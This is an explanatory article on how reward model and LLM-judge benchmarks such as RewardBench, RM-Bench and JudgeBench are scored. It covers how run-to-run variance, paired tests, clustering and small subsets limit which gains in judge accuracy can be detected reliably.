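# Run-to-run variance and statistical significance of gains on reward model benchmarks

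## What reward benchmarks measure and how a judge's score is computed

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use reward models during training to signal which answers a language model should give more often, and after training to pick the best of several candidate answers. A reward model benchmark is a collection of test items, each containing a prompt, a response known to be better, and one or more worse responses. The benchmark score is roughly the percentage of items on which the reward model scores the better response highest.

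Many newer reward models are generative judges, language models that write out their reasoning before they say which response is better. Papers on generative judges often claim progress based on a gain of one to three points on a benchmark. But a judge's score can change even if its judging ability stays the same. Whether a gain of that size shows real improvement depends on how large these changes are, which depends on how the benchmarks are built.

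### Scalar reward models and generative judges

The older kind of reward model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People read a prompt with two responses and choose one, and developers train a copy of the language model on many such choices. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, describe the usual design. The network reads the prompt and the response together and condenses them into one summary, typically its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A small final layer turns that summary into a single number. This is a scalar reward model. Its numbers have a standard reading, the Bradley–Terry model:

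$$P(y_1 \text{ better than } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the model's score for a response. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 1 higher than the other has about a 73% chance.

The basic benchmark score ignores how far apart two responses' scores are. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, counts a win whenever the better response gets the higher score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a scalar model that assigned 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". This counts as a win, even though the margin is only 0.01. A longer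 version of the wrong answer got 4.66, which counts as a loss against the correct one-sentence explanation.

A generative judge produces text instead. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical example from its judge, EvalPlanner. The prompt describes a French pub called The Phoenix and asks for only two attributes, its name and type of place. Response A gives both but adds the location and price range, while Response B gives only the two requested. The judge writes a plan with three checks and a reference answer, then works through the checks. It notes that both responses leave out the word "French", and picks B because A includes material the prompt did not ask for.

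EvalPlanner is a pairwise judge, which reads both responses at once and picks the better one. A pointwise judge reads and scores one response at a time, and the response with the higher score wins. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) train both kinds of judge in *J1*.

Either way, the model generates the text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software either draws one at random according to those probabilities or always takes the most probable (greedy decoding). With random draws, a second run on The Phoenix could produce a different analysis and perhaps a different verdict. A scalar model doesn't have this source of variation because it computes its score without selecting tokens.

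### Training a judge on its verdicts

People have written few explanations of why one response is better than another, so a judge has few good analyses to learn from. Verdicts are much easier to check. Saha and colleagues therefore had the judge write five plans for each prompt and make eight attempts at carrying out each plan, then trained it to prefer the attempts that ended in the right verdict.

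Whitehouse and colleagues train a judge with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They use about 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one is known. For 17,000 of these, the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and a language model wrote the worse response by answering an altered version of the prompt. The other 5,000 are mathematics problems, where the worse response has the wrong final answer. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. In a stricter variant, it gets the 1 only if its verdict is correct in both orders of the two responses.

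The reasoning receives no direct reward, so it changes during training only because some ways of reasoning lead to correct verdicts more often than others. The training reward and the benchmark score are therefore nearly the same quantity, measured on different pairs. This makes it natural for papers on such judges to report benchmark accuracy as their main result.

### Four benchmarks and their scoring rules

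**RewardBench** has 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). Chat pairs mostly set a good answer against a clearly weaker one. Chat Hard has trick questions, and responses that look fine but answer a slightly different prompt. In Safety, the better response is sometimes a refusal and sometimes a helpful answer to a harmless question that contains alarming words. Reasoning contrasts correct code with buggy code in six programming languages (984 pairs) and correct mathematics with incorrect mathematics (447 pairs). *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on another reasoning judge, swaps the Safety and Reasoning counts, so using its figures would give the wrong precision for those two section scores.

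The headline RewardBench score is an average of section scores, not the share of the 2,985 pairs that a model gets right. Within a section every prompt counts equally, except in Reasoning, where Lambert and colleagues give the mathematics pairs extra weight so that mathematics and code each make up half. Their original formula also includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, which has about 17,200 pairs from older preference data and counts at half weight. Some models have no Prior Sets score, and their average covers only the other four sections. Two RewardBench scores are comparable only if the same formula produced both. ArmoRM, the top model in the 2024 table, scores 89.0 with Prior Sets, while the plain mean of its other four section scores is 90.8.

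**RM-Bench** tests whether a reward model responds to content or to style. It has 1,327 prompts: 129 in chat, 441 in safety, 529 in mathematics and 228 in code. (The text of the paper mentions 183 chat prompts, but its table has 129, and so does *Patterning in Practice* (2026).) Each prompt has three better and three worse responses, one of each per style: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every better response with every worse one gives nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues call accuracy Normal on the three where the styles match, Easy on the three where the better response has the more elaborate style, and Hard on the three where the worse one does. The headline figure averages the four domains with equal weight.

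Papers report different sizes for RM-Bench. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) gives 1,327 samples, while Whitehouse and colleagues give 4,000. The larger figure probably comes from counting each prompt once per difficulty level (1,327 × 3 = 3,981), since *RM-R1* describes every sample as containing "three prompts of varying difficulty". Counting all nine comparisons per prompt gives 11,943. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs a pairwise judge on both response orders of each comparison, or 18 times per prompt, for a total of 23,886 judgments. These larger counts don't add prompts, and a judge that confuses superposition with entanglement will tend to fail several of the nine comparisons together, so 1,327 is the safer number to use when estimating precision.

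**JudgeBench** is smaller and harder. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with checkable answers several times each, and kept the questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so their style is little help in identifying the correct one. The GPT-4o set has 350 pairs (154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding). A separate set, with responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has 270 pairs (154, 51, 34 and 31, in the same order). Whitehouse and colleagues report only the GPT-4o set, whereas He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, merge the two into 620 pairs.

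A pairwise judge sees each JudgeBench pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. The pair counts as correct if both verdicts are correct, or if one is correct and the other is a tie. It counts as an error if the two verdicts favour different responses. A judge that tossed a coin each time would therefore score 25%, while a scalar reward model that assigned random numbers would score 50%, because it rates each response separately and has no order to swap. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, Whitehouse and colleagues show each pair once, in random order, so a coin toss would score 50%. Columns in the same results table can therefore follow different scoring rules.

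**RewardBench 2** (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and new to public benchmarks. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the model must rank the correct one first, so guessing earns 25%. The six domains are Factuality (475), Precise Instruction Following (160), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495) and Ties (102), and the headline score is their unweighted average. Precise Instruction Following uses constraints such as answering without the letter "u". Ties contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The Ties score depends on both whether every right answer ranks above every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

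There is more than one way to run this test on generative judges. Malik and colleagues tried a ranking prompt, which shows all four responses and asks for the best, and a rating prompt, which asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each response separately. Judges often give several responses the same rating, and a correct response that ties for first place earns 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 of a point when two, three or four responses share that place. Ties always requires the rating prompt because some of its prompts have more than 20 responses, according to the documentation in allenai's *RewardBench* code repository. For each model, Malik and colleagues report the score from whichever prompt did better. That seems fair to judges that handle one format badly, but the higher of two noisy scores is on average slightly too high. *Open Rubric System* instead compares the correct response with each incorrect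 one in both orders.

### What one item is worth

JudgeBench weights every pair equally, so one of its 350 pairs is worth 0.29 points. On the coding subset, which has 42 pairs, one pair is worth 2.4 points. When Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct with the same prompt, the models scored 56.57 and 56.86, a difference of one pair (198 against 199). Four of the five scalar reward models they tested scored exactly 50.00 on coding, or 21 pairs out of 42.

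The other benchmarks average over sections of unequal size, so an item's effect on the overall score depends on which section it is in. The table shows how much the score changes when one item goes from wrong to right. The RewardBench figure assumes the four-section average, and the RM-Bench figure assumes that all nine comparisons for a prompt change together.

| Benchmark and part | Items in the part | Points in the part's own score | Points in the headline score |
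|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 358 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| RewardBench, code within Reasoning | 984 | 0.05 (of the Reasoning score) | 0.01 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 129 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 529 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| RewardBench 2, Ties | 102 | about 1.0 | about 0.16 |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o coding | 42 | 2.4 | 0.29 |
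| JudgeBench, Claude coding | 31 | 3.2 | 0.37 |

A one-point gain on RewardBench could thus come from judging about 14 more Chat pairs correctly, or about 79 more code pairs. On JudgeBench it takes three or four more pairs of any kind. RewardBench's small subsets carry more weight per pair, and a gain that a paper highlights on one of them may come from only a handful of pairs.

### Five reasons a score can move

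A score can change between evaluations or between training runs for the following reasons, even if the method has not improved.

| Source of variation | What changes | Does a scalar reward model escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A different set of test items, equally good, would give a different score | No |
| Decoding | Random draws of tokens lead to different reasoning and sometimes a different verdict | Yes |
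| Numerics and serving | Batch size, number format and hardware alter the rounding inside the model | No |
| Response order | The verdict depends on which response comes first | Yes |
| Training run | The same recipe with another random seed gives a slightly different model | No |

A scalar model has no decoding noise because it generates no text, and no order effects because it scores each response separately. A pointwise generative judge also avoids order effects, but it is still subject to decoding noise. Numerical error can still affect a scalar model's scores, and rounding could change the outcome when the lead is as small as the 0.01 in the Schrödinger example. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, written by the maintainers of the benchmark's software, describes a report of variable results from a scalar model on a dataset of preference pairs.

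Both kinds of model vary between training runs because the order of the training data and the starting values of any new layers are random. A judge trained by reinforcement learning also learns from verdicts it sampled itself, so chance differences in early samples can change what it learns next.

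## Statistical theory: how large a gain each benchmark can detect

A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of items, and another set of equally good items would give a slightly different average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random sample from an unlimited pool of possible items. The judge's true accuracy is its accuracy on the whole pool, and the benchmark score estimates it. For JudgeBench the pool is fairly narrow, because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently.

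### The error bar on one score

On any single item a judge is either right (1) or wrong (0). If its true accuracy is $p$, that result has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and the average over $n$ independent items has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

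For a judge that scores 60% on JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 350}$, or 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from 54.9 to 65.1. On the 42 coding pairs, the same accuracy has a standard error of 7.6 points and an interval of about 15 points either way. A scalar reward model that scores 60% on coding may therefore be no better than random, which earns 50%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

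### Reruns and fresh items

A generative judge can be right about an item on one run and wrong on the next. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it judges item $i$ correctly on a given run. (For a scalar reward model, $p_i$ is 0 or 1, apart from numerical effects.) If developers run the judge $R$ times and average the results, the variance of the score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{R}\right]$$

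The first part is item sampling error, which arises because a sample may happen to contain too many easy items. The second part is decoding noise, which shrinks as $R$ grows.

The ordinary standard error of a single run already includes decoding noise, because the two parts of the variance add up to $p(1-p)$. One part, $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$, equals the mean of $p_i^2$ minus $p^2$. The other, the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$, equals $p$ minus the mean of $p_i^2$. The $p_i^2$ terms cancel in the sum, which leaves $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$.

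Suppose a judge is always right on 175 of the JudgeBench pairs, always wrong on 105, and right half the time on the other 70. Its expected score is 60%. Repeated runs on the same pairs would scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, all of it from the 70 uncertain pairs. Combining this scatter with the 2.6-point standard error would give 2.9 points, but that would count the same noise twice because the standard error already includes it.

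Averaging ten runs of this judge only lowers the standard error from 2.6 to 2.4 points, because most of the variance comes from differences between pairs. Treating the 3,500 verdicts as 3,500 separate items would give a standard error of 0.8 points, which is far too small. Miller warns against this mistake, as does *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations.

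A ranking of two judges could therefore change in another run on the same items because of decoding noise alone, or on a fresh set of items because of both decoding noise and the choice of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources prediction noise and data noise, and argues that accounting for prediction noise alone is enough only when the particular items are the goal, as in a driving test with published questions. A claim that one method produces better judges is about fresh items as well as these 350 pairs, so error bars based only on the spread between reruns are too narrow for it.

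Wang shows that it is much better to estimate rerun noise by computing the variance of the verdicts on each item and averaging over items than by taking the standard deviation of the overall benchmark scores. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the variance estimate based on overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the one based on individual items.

Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove decoding noise, even though it nominally gives the same text every time. In one example, the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is 1/12 and the decoding part is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Greedy decoding makes every item with $p_i$ above one half a certain success and every other item a certain failure. The decoding part falls to zero, but the item part rises to 1/4, so a single run is as noisy as before and averaging repeated runs no longer helps.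 If the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead, greedy decoding also moves the expected score from 67% to 75%.

Miller's example assumes the answer is a single token. A judge that reasons first is less predictable, because the most probable reasoning text may not lead to the most probable verdict. Still, Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a code-understanding benchmark. Differences between items made up most of the noise at temperature 0.2 and decoding made up most of it at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same.

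### Two judges on the same items

If two judges at 60% each had their own set of 350 pairs, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be $\sqrt{2}$ times 2.6, or 3.7 points. Usually both judges see the same items, which allows a more precise comparison. Items that both get right or both get wrong have no effect on the difference. Only the discordant items matter, the ones that exactly one judge gets right. If judge B alone is right on $b$ items and judge A alone on $c$, then B's gain is $(b-c)/n$. With $d = (b+c)/n$ for the share of discordant items, the paired standard error is

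$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - (b-c)^2/n^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The approximation works when the gain is small. McNemar's test uses the same two counts, $b$ and $c$. If the judges are equally good, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either one, so the test checks whether the split between $b$ and $c$ is more uneven than fair coin tosses would usually produce.

*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that shows a judge the same four responses in seven orders and combines the results. On 300 Factuality items from RewardBench 2, the method corrected 17 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors and introduced 7, a gain of 3.3 points. The standard error of that gain is 1.6 points in a paired analysis and would be 2.6 points in an unpaired one. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the method corrected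 21 errors and introduced 5, a gain of 5.3 points (p = 0.0025).

The Claude result is borderline. The large-sample version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.041, which is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact version, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives the p = 0.064 that Huang and colleagues report. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five paired tests on simulated sets of 500 items. All five had false alarm rates close to 5%, but the exact test detected real differences slightly less often than the large-sample version (a median of 76% of the time, against 79%). It makes sense to choose the test before looking at the results.

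The exact test also sets a minimum size for a gain to be significant at the 5% level. If all the discordant items favour one judge, five items give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031. Six pairs on JudgeBench are 1.7 points, so with one result per pair for each judge, no smaller gain on JudgeBench can be significant under the exact test, however many pairs are discordant.

Papers rarely report how many items were discordant, but accuracy gives a rough idea. For two judges with the same accuracy $p$ whose results have a correlation of $r$, the expected share is

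$$d = 2p(1-p)(1-r)$$

Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons between models, pairing cut the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15, which also implies a correlation of about 0.5. For the judges that Huang and colleagues tested, Wang's rule predicts that slightly over 10% of items would be discordant, but the actual shares were 8.7% and 8.0%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used regression to predict the overlap between two language models from the baseline's accuracy and the size of the gain.

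Similar judges disagree less, but decoding noise limits how far the share can fall. Take the judge from the earlier example, with its 70 uncertain pairs, and run it twice. On average 35 pairs (10%) will be discordant, and the gap between the two scores will have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, even though it is the same judge. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the items have in common, but it can't cancel the separate random draws:

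$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gain}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i^B - p_i^A) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i^A(1-p_i^A) + \text{mean of } p_i^B(1-p_i^B)}{R}\right]$$

Wang found that in paired comparisons, decoding typically contributes more variance than the items do, at least at ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many runs to between 2 and 4. These figures come from benchmarks that score a model's own answers, so they may not apply to judges.

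### Averages over unequal sections

The formulas so far give every item equal weight, as JudgeBench does. RewardBench averages four section scores, so the variance of its overall score is the sum of the four section variances divided by 16. The table shows this calculation for a judge with section accuracies of 95, 83, 92 and 95%.

| RewardBench section | Pairs | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Share of the headline variance |
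|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 83% | 1.8 | 53% |
| Safety | 740 | 92% | 1.0 | 17% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 95% | 0.6 | 7% |

The headline score of 91.25 has a standard error of 0.60 points. Chat Hard contributes more than half of the variance because it is fairly small and is the section where the judge is least accurate. Reasoning has almost half of the pairs but contributes very little variance. If the score were the share of all 2,985 pairs that the judge got right, the standard error would be 0.48 points.

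RM-Bench has the same issue, but worse. Its 129 chat prompts are only about a tenth of the total, but they account for nearly half of the variance in the headline score if accuracy is the same in all four domains.

### Several comparisons on one prompt

Because a judge tends to get several of RM-Bench's nine comparisons on a prompt wrong together, the 11,943 comparisons carry less information than 11,943 independent items would. Statisticians call the comparisons on one prompt a cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect:

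$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of results in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With $m = 9$, the design effect is $1 + 8\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0, all 11,943 comparisons count as independent. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 5 and the comparisons are equivalent to about 2,390 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to only 1,327, one per prompt.

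Measured values of $\rho$ vary a lot between benchmarks. Miller found that the clustered standard error for MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, was 1.88 times the naive one. Squaring this gives a design effect of 3.5, so $\rho$ was about 0.28. RM-Bench also repeats each problem in several versions, and the same $\rho$ would make its comparisons equivalent to about 3,700 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, had a $\rho$ of about 0.9 and a design effect of about 40, which made it equivalent to only about 130 independent questions.

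On RM-Bench, a judge that favours elaborate formatting tends to get the Easy comparisons on a prompt right and the Hard ones wrong, which lowers the correlation between them. The top scalar model in the table by Liu and colleagues got 89.0% of the Easy comparisons right and 46.6% of the Hard ones.

A comparison of two judges depends on how correlated their differences are across items in the same cluster. This correlation can be much lower or higher than the correlation between one judge's results. Kotawala measured it for neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. The median was 0.001, but even a small correlation can matter because each subject has about 859 questions. In one comparison, the two models differed mainly in particular subjects, so the correlation was 0.036, and the number of questions needed to confirm the gap rose from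 432 to 13,621. Something similar could happen on RM-Bench if a new judge is mainly better at ignoring style, since its gains would fall on several Hard comparisons of the same prompt.

The code items form another kind of cluster, because Lambert and colleagues took RewardBench's code pairs from HumanEvalPack, which has the same 164 problems in six programming languages. Even if a judge always got all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong, the standard error of the headline score in the example above would rise only from 0.60 to 0.63 points. RM-Bench's 228 code prompts come from the same collection, so at least 64 of them repeat another prompt's problem. Even 1,327 therefore slightly overstates the number of independent items.

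### The smallest gain a benchmark can reliably detect

Suppose a judge's true gain is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The measured gain will be above that threshold about half the time and below it the other half, so the test will miss a real improvement in about half of all attempts. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

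$$\text{MDD} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this formula to methods for answering questions about videos. Two of the methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable gain was 8.3 points. Other changes affected only 2.5% to 7.5% of answers, so a 3.0-point gain from one of them was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from a method that changed many answers.

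The table applies the formula to the three main benchmarks. The headline rows account for section averaging and assume the same share of discordant items in every section. For RM-Bench, $\rho$ is the correlation of the difference between the two judges across comparisons of the same prompt.

| Smallest detectable gain, in points | 5% discordant | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, 350 pairs | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
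| RewardBench, headline | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard only | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| RM-Bench, headline, $\rho = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| RM-Bench, headline, $\rho = 1$ | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

Wang's rule suggests which column to use. By this rule, two judges with accuracies near 60% on JudgeBench would disagree on about 24% of pairs, so the minimum detectable difference is 7.3 points. On RewardBench, it is 1.7 points for the section accuracies in the earlier example. On RM-Bench, it is between 2.4 and 3.2 points for judges at 85% in every domain, depending on $\rho$. The rule is approximate, and two versions of the same judge may disagree less than it predicts. But even if they disagreed on only 5% of pairs, a comparison on JudgeBench would have less than the standard 80% power to detect a true gain of three points.

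Smaller gains can reach significance, but not reliably. With 24% of pairs discordant, a real two-point gain on JudgeBench would be significant about one time in eight. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a method failed. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways of reducing judges' biases on 400 items, advises readers to read such results as "no evidence of effect" rather than "no effect".

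Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a three-point difference. The example assumes two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. The difference between their scores then has a variance of 1/12, but Miller mistakenly uses 1/9. Correcting this reduces the requirement to 727 questions. This calculation assumes scores with no decoding noise. With one sampled verdict per item and the same spread of difficulty, the formula gives about 3,600 items, more than any of the three benchmarks has.

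Results from ordinary language model benchmarks fit these calculations. Kotawala compared every pair of five models on four tests, for 40 comparisons in total, and checked whether each gap was at least 2.8 standard errors. None of the seven gaps of two points or less met that threshold, but six of the ten gaps between two and five points did, as did all 23 larger ones. On one of the tests, which had 10,042 questions, a gap of 0.46 points was borderline significant (p = 0.049 or 0.054, depending on the version of McNemar's test).

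Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in calculating how many items a benchmark needs. Many calculators give the number for an unpaired comparison, and users may multiply it by $1 - r$ to adjust for pairing. With three common formulas and tools, this gives half the correct number because their output accounts for the variance of only one of the two models. In Kotawala's example, the shortcut gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

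The formula for the minimum detectable difference can give impossible values for small samples. A gain cannot exceed the share of discordant items, because only those items contribute to it. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of 322 items in twelve languages, the five top systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of items. At the benchmark's stricter 1% significance level, the smallest detectable difference is also 3.6 points, so nearly every disagreement would have to favor the same system. For a single language, with about 26 items and 3% discordance, the formula gives 11.6 points, well above the 3-point maximum, because it relies on an approximation that does not hold for such small samples.

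### Error bars on small subsets

That approximation comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like. Miller recommends it as the default for benchmark error bars. It works for any score with finite variance if there are enough questions, and it extends easily to paired comparisons and clustered questions. Miller considers the bootstrap, which resamples the items thousands of times, unnecessary in ordinary cases.

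Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many benchmarks are too small for intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. The bootstrap also failed on small sets. The same problem appeared when they simulated clustered items and when they compared two models, whether on separate items or the same ones.

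The normal formula works worst near 0 and 100%. A judge that gets every item right has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval, with $\hat{p}$ for the measured accuracy and $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

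This pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and always stays between 0 and 100%. The Bayesian version first treats every accuracy as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ items, it takes the middle 95% of a $\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+n-s)$ distribution. For two models on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that also estimates the correlation between their results.

On the full JudgeBench, the choice between normal and Wilson intervals makes almost no difference. At 60% on 350 pairs, the normal interval is 54.9% to 65.1% and the Wilson interval is 54.8% to 65.0%. On the 42 coding pairs, the difference depends on the score. A judge with 25 correct gets a normal interval of 45% to 74% and a Wilson interval of 44% to 73%. With 40 correct, the normal interval is 89% to 102%, which includes impossible values, and the Wilson interval is 84% to 99%.

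The 92.5% figure may also be too pessimistic for typical judges. Drawing accuracies evenly from 0 to 100% produces many extreme values, where the normal formula does worst. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested similar methods on both simulated and real evaluation data. A standard interval based on the central limit theorem contained the true value 91% of the time with 100 simulated items and 95% of the time with 100 real ones. With 15 items, the figures were 72% and 86%. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95% throughout.

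Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for benchmarks with thousands of items, but decline to name a size below which it fails. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets. They also point out that a large benchmark made of small subtasks doesn't justify normal error bars for each subtask. This applies to RewardBench, where some subsets have fewer than 50 pairs, and to JudgeBench's coding pairs. McNemar's exact test avoids the normal approximation, but on such small subsets it can detect only large gains. On the 42 coding pairs, a new judge needs a net lead of at least six pairs, or 14 points, for a significant result, and a larger lead if it also gets some pairs wrong that the old judge got right.

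## Repeated-run experiments: sampling temperature and decoding seeds

Decoding noise depends on how often a judge changes its verdict on the same item, which researchers can only measure by running the judge again. A judge can change many individual verdicts between runs while its average score stays nearly the same. One study found that judges go against their usual verdict about one time in seven, and others found that average scores hardly move.

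### How temperature spreads out a judge's verdicts

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score $z_i$. The software turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a sampling temperature of $T = 1$, the software uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. At $T = 1$, one run in five ends with B. At $T = 0.5$, about one run in 17 does, and greedy decoding always gives A.

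When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, sampled runs can diverge long before the verdict. The pairwise judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning. If the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a sampled analysis of that length would match the greedy one less than 1% of the time. Most differences would be harmless changes of wording, but one could be an arithmetic error or a different criterion, and the rest of the analysis would build on it.

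In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how uncertain a judge is at the point of giving its verdict. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench responses without explaining its choice, the verdict had an average standard deviation of 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the figure fell to 0.002. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215. The researchers used greedy decoding for the reasoning, which gave them only one analysis per prompt, so these drops don't show that reasoning makes a judge more repeatable. GPT-4o's verdict is nearly fixed by the end of its analysis, so nearly all of its decoding noise must come from variation in the analysis.

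Fixing the decoding seed makes the random draws repeat, at least in principle, but the score still comes from only one set of draws, and another seed could give a different score.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows how strongly temperature affects individual scores. A judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Yet the rank correlation between the average scores and the responses' known levels stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures. This was a fairly easy test, since the responses came from three widely spaced levels and each average covered five runs.

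### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 questions from ten categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. Each question had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged each pair of responses 50 times at temperature 1 and could answer A, B or tie.

The flip rate of a question is the share of its 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of questions caused most of the instability. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions (28%). In the question-by-question results, GPT-4o-mini had no flips on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini had none on 14, although the paper's summary table gives 8 and 10. The highest flip rate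 was 56%, on a question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, at 44%. A flip rate can exceed 50% because the judges could return ties.

The two judges were often unstable on different questions. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46%, while GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict. The level of decoding noise on a benchmark therefore depends on the judge.

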